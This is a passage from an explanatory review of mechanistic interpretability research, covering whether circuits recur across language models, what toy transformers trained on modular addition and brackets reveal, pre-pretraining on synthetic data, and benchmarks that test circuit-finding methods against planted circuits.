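In models with at least 160 million parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last link. They didn't change abruptly when heads swapped roles. The circuits differed somewhat between model sizes. For example, the one in Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads, and larger models tended to have larger circuits.

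This is decent evidence that the main steps of the algorithm persist, but with a share of 50%, other computation could also contribute a lot. The researchers chose the heads at each point by testing whether they behaved as expected, so the shares measure only how much such heads contribute. All the models came from one family and had the same training data. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may give different results.

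Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, had already studied a far larger model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They examined how the model answers multiple-choice questions, specifically how it gets from the right answer to the letter that labels it. They couldn't have started with the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, because it got only 26% of the questions right, about what guessing would give, compared with 68% for the large one.

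The usual methods worked on this model. Forty-five components, 32 of them attention heads, accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the right letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. "Content gatherer" heads bring information from the text of the right answer to the last token, and "correct letter" heads use it to attend to the matching letter and copy it. GPT-2 Medium uses a similar sequence of steps to name the colour of an object, so the sequence seems to recur in models of very different sizes.

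The information that the correct letter heads use was harder to explain. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the heads look for "the Nth item in a list". They made a three-dimensional version of the signals that direct each head's attention, and it worked as well as the full signals when the options were labelled A, B, C and D. If the signals represented only an item's place in the list, this version should also have worked with other labels, but with random letters it recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers, the model did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute little.

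Chinchilla is now an old model, and much smaller models have since learned the skill. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) studied it in Qwen 2.5 models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) found that the token that best represents an option varies between models. It is usually the line break after the option, but in some models it can be the option's label.

### Comparing model families

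Xu used the ablation test from the last section to compare three models with about 1 billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The models come from different developers or differ in design. As before, Xu selected heads by where they attend and, as a control, used random heads from the same layers.

Xu found four induction heads in OLMoE, three in Pythia 1B and three in OLMo 1B. In each model, removing either these heads or the previous-token heads brought accuracy on random-token sequences close to zero, which suggests that the two types of head work together. However, the intact models were right only 1–5% of the time on this test, and removing random heads from OLMoE also reduced its accuracy, from 4.8% to 1.3%.

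The results were much less uniform for tasks with several steps. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested the same three models on IOI, greater-than, continuing an ordered sequence, and recalling which person lives in which city. The table shows how removing different heads changed accuracy on IOI, in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
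| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Heads that attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on nearly every prompt, but each relied most on a different type of head. The large drop in Pythia 1B after removing its previous-token heads doesn't seem to reflect general damage, because removing the same heads didn't affect its accuracy on greater-than. Across the four tasks, no two task-model pairs depended on the same type of head to a similar extent.

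Xu concludes that the models implement IOI in different ways. The table doesn't quite establish this, because the effect of ablating heads also depends on how well backup heads replace them. In GPT-2 small, this test would have ranked the Name Movers as unimportant, because other heads take over the copying when the Name Movers are ablated.

Pythia 1B may have a similar backup. Removing the heads that attend to the correct name slightly improved its accuracy, but removing them together with the heads that attend to the repeated name reduced the mean logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47. OLMoE also uses the heads that attend to the repeated name, since removing them reduced its logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95 without lowering accuracy. The three models could therefore share several steps of the algorithm but differ in which step they depend on most, which would also fit what Tigges and colleagues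 found in Pythia.

Xu also had only one training run of each model. Since ten runs of Pythia-160M needed from one to five heads, some of the differences in the table could come from the seed rather than the family. Xu acknowledges that the study can't separate the two.

Xu also tested a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and found that it preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues had measured 99.3% for GPT-2 small. Xu's earlier study used a copy of GPT-2 trained on different data. If this is the same copy, GPT-2's architecture alone doesn't guarantee that a model can pick out the right name.

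Much larger models from different families also differ in how they distribute attention. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024), models had to recall an item from a fixed number of steps earlier. The most focused attention head in Qwen 2 72B gave 72% of its attention to the correct item, while the most focused head in Llama 3.1 70B gave it 8.5%. Attention alone doesn't show what either model relied on.

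### What a practical use needs

The evidence that algorithms recur across models is better than the evidence that components do, though it covers few tasks. Which of the two matters depends on how the finding will be used. Knowing the algorithm may be enough to predict a model's mistakes, such as those caused by repeating the right name in IOI.

Changing or monitoring a model requires knowing which components that particular model uses. For example, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) describes a mechanism for linking a word such as "what" to its role later in the sentence. The mechanism appears in several sizes of Pythia and in Gemma 3, at different depths. But to use it to influence a model's grammar, the researchers scaled the output of three specific heads, and the heads with the same numbers in another model would probably do something else.

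Choosing heads in a new model by their expected attention pattern is risky too. On the task about people and cities, Xu selected five heads in Pythia 1B that attended to the right city. Removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, so a developer who strengthened them to improve the model might well have made it worse.

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a larger model's important components from a smaller model's. If $s_S$ lists the importance scores of the small model's components, a learned matrix $W$ converts them into predicted scores for the large model:

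$$\hat{s}_L = s_S W$$

The researchers trained the matrix $W$ on five tasks and tested it on a sixth. They measured faithfulness as they kept increasing numbers of the top-ranked components, and combined the results into one score. An untrained matrix scored 0.25. For transfer from the 1-billion- to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, the learned matrix averaged 0.44 across six tasks, compared with 0.38 for searching the larger model directly, but the learned matrix scored only 0.31 on IOI.

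Transfer was weaker between less similar models. On multiple choice, the best transfer from Llama 3 1B to 8B scored 0.51, while a direct search scored 1.02. From the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to the 3-billion-parameter one, the scores were 0.37 for transfer and 1.13 for direct search. Matching layers by relative depth, without learning $W$, scored 0.25 on every task for the closest Llama pair, no better than the untrained matrix. Position may be a better guide to very general components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the heads many tasks need are at similar positions in several Llama and Qwen models, usually in the first or second layer.

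*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, ran one search method on IOI and greater-than in six model families without adjusting it for each family. Each run took between 86 seconds and about six minutes on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, so for models of this size it may be easier to repeat the search. The search ranks components, but a researcher still has to test what they do in the new model. The algorithm found in an earlier model suggests which roles to test for.

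## Training models on algorithmic tasks

Researchers can also train a small transformer on a single algorithmic task, find the algorithm it learned, and test whether a language model uses the same one. All the small model's weights serve that task, so researchers can hope to explain the whole model. Some researchers instead continue training such models on ordinary text to find out whether learning the algorithmic task first makes it easier to learn from the text.

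### Modular addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 60 + 70 gives 17. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised these, but needed about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the other pairs right.

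The model treats each number as an angle. For some whole number $k$, the number $a$ becomes $k \times a/113$ turns of a circle. With $k = 14$, the number 60 becomes 7.43 turns. Full turns make no difference, so this is the same as 0.43 turns, or 156°. The number 70 becomes 242°. The two angles add to 398°, which is the same as 38°, the angle for 17. The model doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because 113 corresponds to exactly 14 full turns.

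The model represents each angle by its sine and cosine. If $w = 2\pi k/113$, it can get from the two numbers to their sum with the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The attention and MLP layers compute these, and the output weights then give each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer.

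With a single value of $k$, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. For $k = 14$, the answer 25 scores 0.998, because adding 8 to a number turns its angle by 112/113 of a circle, almost a full turn. Nanda and colleagues found that their model used five values of $k$. The table shows the scores for 60 + 70 with each value weighted equally.

| $k$ | Score for 17 (right) | Score for 25 (wrong) |
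|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 |

This account is far more complete than any description of a language model circuit so far. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the model's output made its predictions considerably worse, while removing all the other frequencies improved them. When the researchers replaced the output with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the loss on pairs outside the training set fell from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005.

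Even so, the task doesn't determine the algorithm. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could make a network learn a qualitatively different mechanism for modular addition. Researchers call the method above the "Clock" and one alternative the "Pizza". If two small transformers can solve the same problem differently, finding the Clock in one of them is weak evidence that a language model uses it. Nanda and colleagues also caution that larger models use more and larger circuits to solve much harder tasks.

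### Looking for rotations in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock in three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using ordinary sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They first examined how GPT-J represents the numbers from 0 to 360 and found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a period of 100 and a straight-line component, which together give the helix:

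$$h(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right]^{\top} \quad \text{with a sine and cosine for each } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The matrix $C$, which the researchers fitted to the model's activity, places these nine values in the residual stream.

Rotation with a period of 10 gives the last digit of a sum. For 36 + 59, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. Together they make 1.5 turns, which is the same position as 0.5, so the last digit is 5. The longer period and the straight line carry information about the size of the answer. The straight line matters because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, while on all four circles 30 and 130 are in the same place.

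To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with a different first number, then replaced the activity at that number with the helix fit for the original number. At the layer where this worked best, it raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activity for the original number. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the method doesn't find a helix in just any data.

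GPT-J seems to add in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into scores for possible answers. The researchers suspect that the model builds the sum with the same trigonometric identities as the small transformer, but they couldn't isolate this step. There is therefore better evidence that language models represent numbers as positions on circles than that they add by rotating those positions.

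The helix also doesn't explain everything these models do with numbers. When GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5, the helix raised the right answer's logit by 5.16, while a general-purpose summary of the same size raised it by 6.65. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods that a model combines, and the bag of heuristics could be another.

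The toy model mainly gave researchers the hypothesis that a network can add with angles, which suggested what kind of pattern to look for in language models. The exact frequencies differ. The small transformer's frequencies don't match decimal digits, and with $k = 14$ its pattern repeats about every 8.07 numbers. The language models' periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 fit the way people write numbers, so a search for the small transformer's exact frequencies would have found nothing.

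### Accounts that fail on new structures

An explanation of how a small model works may not hold even for the same model on new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as "([]){}". To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models became almost perfectly accurate on new arrangements of opening and closing brackets, and were about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

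To understand how the second layer finds the right bracket, the researchers simplified the queries and keys that determine where it attends. Such simplifications are common because people can't visualise vectors with dozens of dimensions. On familiar arrangements, a version with only four dimensions made the same predictions as the full model nearly 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the full model was still almost always right, but the simplified version often predicted mistakes that the full model didn't make.

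In another simplification, the researchers let each token attend only to its best match. This worked well on new arrangements, but on deeper nesting the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original. Someone relying on it would therefore have missed some of the original model's mistakes.

The researchers found similar gaps in larger models they trained to predict the next character in Java functions. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java did not worsen the match. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head, which behaved like an induction head, left the model's prediction unchanged for 75% of repeated names in Java, but for as few as 61% in another language.

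This is awkward for research on algorithmic tasks, because matching brackets and copying names are the parts of programming that most resemble such tasks. However, the head may still do the same thing in PHP, using details that the simplification removed. Friedman and colleagues suggest that such simplifications keep the features that vary most, like whether the nesting depth is odd or even, but can lose weaker features that the model needs for unfamiliar inputs.

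A series of increasingly difficult tasks could help show where an explanation of a model's mechanism starts to fail. TinySQL, a dataset from 2025, falls between toy problems and natural text. Models learn to turn English requests into queries in SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases, and the tasks progress from simple to realistic. As with addition, researchers can check each answer exactly, but the model also has to interpret a sentence, which a model trained on brackets or modular addition never does. If a circuit found on the simplest requests stops working at some level, researchers know roughly which added difficulty to investigate. TinySQL models still learn from data made for the purpose, so a circuit that works at every level would need to be tested in a model trained on ordinary text.

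### Learning brackets before language

In the studies above, researchers look for the same mechanism in two settings. Others test whether learning an abstract task makes a model better at learning language afterwards. They call this first stage "pre-pretraining" because it comes before the usual pretraining on text.

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty et al., 2025) proposed that a good first task should have nested structure, as sentences do, and follow rules that transformers can learn well enough to apply to longer strings. The paper compared several artificial languages. In one, brackets must nest, as in "([{}])". In another, called k-Shuffle Dyck, every bracket must close but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". In a third, each string is a sequence followed by an exact copy, as in "123123".

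They trained Pythia models with 160 million parameters first on one of these languages and then on about 665 million tokens of web text. Crossing brackets worked best, and 500 training steps on them reduced the final loss more than 500 extra steps on web text did. Much longer training on brackets made the result worse. Training on random strings was harmful, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit. The copying language didn't help at any length they tried. A model with 1 billion parameters that started with crossing brackets reached the same loss with 1.10 billion tokens in total instead of 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer.

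Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model kept using what it had learned from brackets. After the bracket stage, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the full model on web text and replaced the output of the other half with averages. The model predicted text and judged grammar much better with the bracket heads intact than with a random half intact, and better than with the half that mattered less for brackets. The bracket heads were therefore unusually important for language too, but the experiment didn't test whether they still performed the same function.

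### Which parts carry the benefit

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to find which part of a pretrained model is useful for learning a second task. They trained tiny transformers on data generated by simple rules, then copied all or only some of the weights into a new model. They set any remaining weights randomly and trained the whole new model on the second task.

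In one of these second tasks, the model reads 30 pairs of markers and values, then one of the markers again, and has to give the value paired with it. The table shows accuracy after this training. A model that started entirely from random weights reached 11.3%.

| First task | All weights copied | Attention only | MLP layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
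| Crossing brackets, 16 types | 18.6% | 16.5% | 8.9% |
| Adding and removing items from a stack | 55.2% | 98.9% | 7.1% |
| Repeating a sequence | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Removing duplicates from a sequence | 18.9% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| Following a cellular automaton | 10.5% | 11.6% | 8.7% |

Copying only the attention layers worked very well for three of the tasks, and much better than copying all the weights. This is probably because the attention layers had learned a general way to find earlier items, while the MLP layers had learned something specific to the first task that interfered with the new one. Training on nested brackets helped only when the researchers copied all the weights.

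When the researchers copied all the weights from a model trained on the automaton, accuracy on adding numbers with their digits reversed rose from 76% to 91%, although results varied a lot between runs. For this task, copying the MLP layers worked better than copying the attention layers. The researchers also combined attention layers trained to remove duplicates with MLP layers trained on the automaton. The combined model reached 94% on finding values, 80% on addition, 83% on reversed addition and 99% on sorting. None of the single-task models they compared it with did reasonably well on all four.

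Training on nested brackets helped far less with language than with finding values, where it produced an 87-point gain. The researchers tested language by having models predict the 64th token of passages from simple children's stories. Training on nested brackets raised accuracy from 40.2% to at most 41.6%, and training on repeating sequences lowered it to 37.9%.

The benefit for language may also come partly from the size of the weights rather than from what the model had learned. Shuffling the weights within each layer destroys any mechanism but keeps the same set of numbers. Shuffling removed much of the benefit on addition and finding values, but less of it on language and sorting.

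### Whether the benefit lasts in larger models

Later studies differ on how much this first stage helps. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, starting with rule-generated data equal to 0.1–0.3% of the training data. To reach the same loss, the models then needed only 55% of the usual natural-language data, 67% of the code and 86% of the informal mathematics. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that starting with automata whose rules come from random neural networks helped more than starting with web text.

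*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba et al., 2026) extended the test to models with up to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of text. Training first on crossing brackets raised average scores on ten benchmarks by about one point in models with 500 million to 3 billion parameters. In one 3-billion-parameter model, it saved at least 21 billion tokens. Training first on ordinary text for the same number of steps made little difference. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.6 points on average.

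But Yamaguchi and colleagues dispute Hu and colleagues' explanation. If the brackets had taught the model something about nested grammar, it should have become better at recognising grammatical sentences. Across 12 combinations of model size and training text, they found a stable improvement in only one. The models improved more reliably at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text. Loss on this task was lower in all 12 combinations, and the improvement was stable in seven. The researchers conclude that brackets teach a model to retrieve information from far back in the text. Training on removing duplicates, which requires knowing whether a token has appeared but not where, lowered benchmark scores by 7.2 points.

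This explanation fits their own experiments better than the earlier ones. Copying a string also requires finding a specific earlier position, yet Hu and colleagues found that training on it didn't help. In the tiny models of Shinnick and colleagues, training on crossing brackets hardly improved retrieval, but training on removing duplicates did if they copied only the attention layers. Yamaguchi and colleagues copied all the weights, so their models trained on removing duplicates may have learned useful attention patterns, with the other weights cancelling the benefit. The models also differ greatly in size, so none of these results refutes the explanation.

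Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, question whether there is a benefit to explain. They first reproduced the result for cellular automata, which reduced perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 5.4%. They then changed only the scale of the random numbers used to initialize the token representations. This improved the model trained without automata by 9.0%, and starting with automata no longer gave an advantage.

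They also compared models trained with the same total computation. Across several model sizes and amounts of text, using part of that computation for brackets or automata never gave a lower loss on natural text than using all of it for natural text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, repeating the text worked better. When training on brackets or automata was added to the usual computation, it helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but with good starting weights the advantage was gone by 1 billion tokens.

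These results don't directly contradict those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who mostly measured benchmark scores in models with up to 7 billion parameters, whereas Stern and colleagues mostly measured loss in models with fewer than 1 billion. But Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary the starting weights, which Stern and colleagues showed can matter more than the abstract data.

### More induction heads without better learning

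These experiments start from an abstract task and test for a benefit. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) instead started from the induction head, a mechanism that language models are known to use, and tried to strengthen it. They inserted sequences of 20 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, into the ordinary training text. At first, about half of the training examples contained such a sequence, and this share fell steadily to zero. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation with and without the copies.

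In the two smaller models, the copies made induction heads appear in earlier layers. This didn't consistently improve the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt. On standard benchmarks, scores were about the same with and without copies. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best. The copies also made all three models worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest.

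The researchers then removed the 2% of heads in each layer that scored highest on a test for induction. The table shows how much this changed the models' scores on the 19 simple tasks, compared with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Model size | Natural text only: induction heads | Natural text only: random heads | With copies: induction heads | With copies: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
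| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained only on natural text depended more on their strongest induction heads than the other models did. Sabry and Belz suggest that the copies led the other models to develop several heads that can replace one another. The smallest model's results are noisy, as the 17.0% gain after removing random heads shows, but the pattern is the same at all three sizes.

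The study is a less direct test at the largest size, because the copies didn't clearly strengthen the mechanism there. The model trained only on natural text developed induction heads in earlier layers, and those heads had higher peaks. The copies also replaced some natural text, which could explain part of the lower performance. In the two smaller models, the mechanism did become more visible, but the models didn't get better at learning from examples.

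### Why a useful first task is not a shared circuit

The claim that GPT-2 small uses the same circuit for IOI and for a paragraph from a novel is about one set of weights. When a model is trained on brackets and then on text, the second stage changes the weights. Better performance on text shows that training on brackets first gave the model a better starting point, but not that the final model can still match brackets or that it reads sentences using the mechanism it learned for brackets.

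Stern and colleagues found that models trained on brackets, automata or computer code start to lose that skill as soon as training on natural text begins. Some components could remain useful after the skill fades, which might be what Hu and colleagues observed in attention heads. But a head that once matched brackets could now connect a verb to its subject, or copy words. Knowing that the head matters in both stages of training doesn't show what it does in the second.

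Conversely, a mechanism can be important in realistic text even if training on the corresponding task doesn't help. Copying is a clear example of a mechanism that models use on both artificial sequences and natural text, since induction heads contribute to predictions on ordinary web pages. Yet in Hu and colleagues' experiments, learning to copy first didn't help models learn language. Models may learn copying easily enough from text that training on it beforehand saves little.

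To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers would need a model that can still do the abstract task after learning language. Stern and colleagues produced such models by making 5% of every training batch abstract data. This preserved the models' ability to do the abstract task but did not significantly improve their performance on natural text. In one of these models, a researcher could find the attention heads that match brackets, disrupt only the signals they use for this, and measure whether the model also gets worse at sentences with one clause inside another.

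## Testing the research methods where the answer is known

When a search finds a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, researchers don't know the correct circuit to check it against. They can compare it with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found, but that circuit is also a hypothesis, and it fails on some prompts. Algorithmic tasks can avoid this problem because their rules are exact enough to write as programs. Researchers can build a program into a transformer, run a search on that transformer, and check whether the search finds the parts that implement the program.

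### Writing a program into the weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations roughly match the parts of a transformer. Operations on individual tokens become MLP layers, and operations that combine information from several positions become attention heads. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream.

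One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP layer writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere. An attention head then averages these numbers over the tokens so far, which gives 0.5 after "x a c x".

Compiled models look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and that no two features share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training them to work with a smaller residual stream. A compressed model for sorting numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. It seemed to store each item's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled model had a separate dimension for each position. The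 original program therefore no longer described the compressed model exactly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar".

### Training a model to contain a circuit

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that get their weights from training but still contain a planned circuit. Of these, 85 implement RASP programs and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues first assign each step of the program to a particular part of the new model, such as an attention head. They then train the model in three ways at once:

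- They run it normally and train it to give the right answer.
- They replace an assigned component's activity with its activity on another input, and make the same replacement in the program. They train the model to match the program's output.
- They do the same to a component with no assigned step, and train the model to keep its original answer.

Components outside the planned circuit still affected the answers in models that lacked the third kind of training. Models that had it passed both replacement tests on every validation example, but some components outside the circuit affected the output when the researchers set them to zero. Gupta and colleagues say the planned circuits may not be entirely true, although many researchers consider setting components to zero, called zero ablation, an unreliable test.

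### Scoring a search against the planted circuit

Most search methods give every connection an importance score. If the right circuit is known, researchers can calculate how well the scores separate its connections from the rest:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{score of a connection in the circuit} > \text{score of a connection outside it})$$

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. Suppose two connections in the circuit score 9 and 4, and three outside it score 6, 2 and 1. There are six ways to pair a connection in the circuit with one outside it, and the one in the circuit scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

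Gupta and colleagues used this measure to compare five methods on 16 of their models. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time, scored best, but the difference between it and attribution patching with averaged derivatives was not statistically significant. Plain attribution patching did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison, based mainly on circuits found by hand, had not shown which of those two was better.

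Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case test, because a method that can't find the circuit in such small models won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models. But a method could also fail because of how the researchers planted the circuit. The derivatives in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection, and they suggest that this hurt the methods that rely on derivatives. Language models may not have this problem.

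A result from MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, also counts against the worst-case argument. On a model with a planted IOI circuit, exact patching of connections had an AUROC of 0.28, worse than random scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it found the most faithful circuits of any method they tested. The two scores measure different things, but someone who rejected exact patching after the first test would have missed the best method on the second.

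### Ideal tests on six circuits

Researchers can also use planted circuits to check tests of circuit quality, since a good test should accept a circuit that is right by construction. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%) and lower on the rest.
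- **Independence:** when researchers ablate the circuit, the score of the remaining model should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** every connection should matter more than most connections from random paths that the researchers add for comparison.

They applied these tests to two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained models.

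| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Share of "x" tokens (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (small transformer) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (small transformer) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures have at least two possible explanations. The IOI circuit as described may include the wrong connections, or GPT-2 small may not have a small, self-contained circuit for IOI. Tests on the compiled models can't show which is correct, because those models contain nothing except the program.

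Some evidence supports the first explanation. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. But these extra connections don't explain the failures on independence, which mean that the rest of the model still carries information about the task.

The equivalence test is also oddly strict, because it counts how often the circuit scores higher but not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference was always 0.01 too low would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss one.

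The circuits did much better in an easier comparison. Those for IOI and greater-than were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The circuits clearly contain important parts of GPT-2 small, even if they don't meet the ideal.

### Ranking methods on familiar and less familiar tasks

Methods developed on IOI may end up suited to IOI in particular. Mueller and colleagues therefore built MIB from two heavily studied tasks, IOI and arithmetic, and two little-studied ones. One of the little-studied tasks is multiple choice about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt. The other is ARC, a set of real school science questions in an easy and a hard version, which is closer to how people test and use language models.

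MIB has no known circuit for these tasks in ordinary language models, so it relies on faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues take circuits of ten sizes from each method, containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with share $k$ of the connections, the main score is

$$\text{distance from the model} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The best score is zero. Averaging over circuit sizes avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but circuits with less than 10% of the connections make up only a tenth of the range. A method could therefore get a good score even if it finds poor circuits at the small sizes that researchers usually try to interpret.

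Attribution patching with averaged derivatives did best overall. One version averages over steps that change the model's input, and the other over steps that change the activity inside the model. The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1 8B, the only model that Mueller and colleagues tested on every task.

| Task | Plain attribution patching | Averaged over inputs | Averaged over activity | Averaged, whole components | Random |
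|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Multiple choice | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Science, easy | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science, hard | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

On the less studied tasks, methods that score individual connections still beat the one that scores whole components, which still beats random choice. The order at the top changes, though, because plain attribution patching ties with or beats both averaged versions on the last three tasks. In the two smaller models that Mueller and colleagues tested on multiple choice, one of the averaged versions still does best. In Llama, all the methods also do worse on the less studied tasks, so near-perfect scores on IOI are a poor guide to how well they can do on science questions.

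The ranking of methods also depends on the aim. MIB has a second score, the area under the faithfulness curve, which is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores on a private test set. Averaging over inputs beat plain attribution patching on the second score for every model and task.

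In a competition on MIB, new methods mostly matched or beat the older ones. One of the strongest entries dropped connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. It scored 0.01, where lower is better, on both IOI and arithmetic in Llama, but 0.45 on multiple choice. Multiple choice has only 110 training examples, so the samples may have been too small for this filter. Another entry, which scores whole paths through the model, got 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. A method that does well on a familiar combination of task and model may therefore do poorly on another.

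### Looking for a variable that may not exist

Mueller and colleagues also compared methods for locating a single variable in a model, such as the carried 1 in addition. To test a candidate location, they record its activity while the model computes 30 + 47, which has no carry, and insert that activity while the model computes 17 + 25. If the location represents the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

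The best method overall learns which directions in the activity to swap, using the hypothesised algorithm as a guide. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activity into features, did no better than the model's raw dimensions. But the best method gave the predicted answer only 65% of the time when used to swap the carry in Llama, even at the best layer. On the easy science questions, it reached 84% for the position of the right option and 99% for the answer itself.

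Two-digit addition is unlikely to be harder to interpret than school science. The 65% score is more likely to be low because Llama, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, doesn't add by carrying. If researchers had compiled a carry step into the model, the score would be evidence against the method. Since they didn't, the score alone can't show whether the method failed or Llama doesn't carry.

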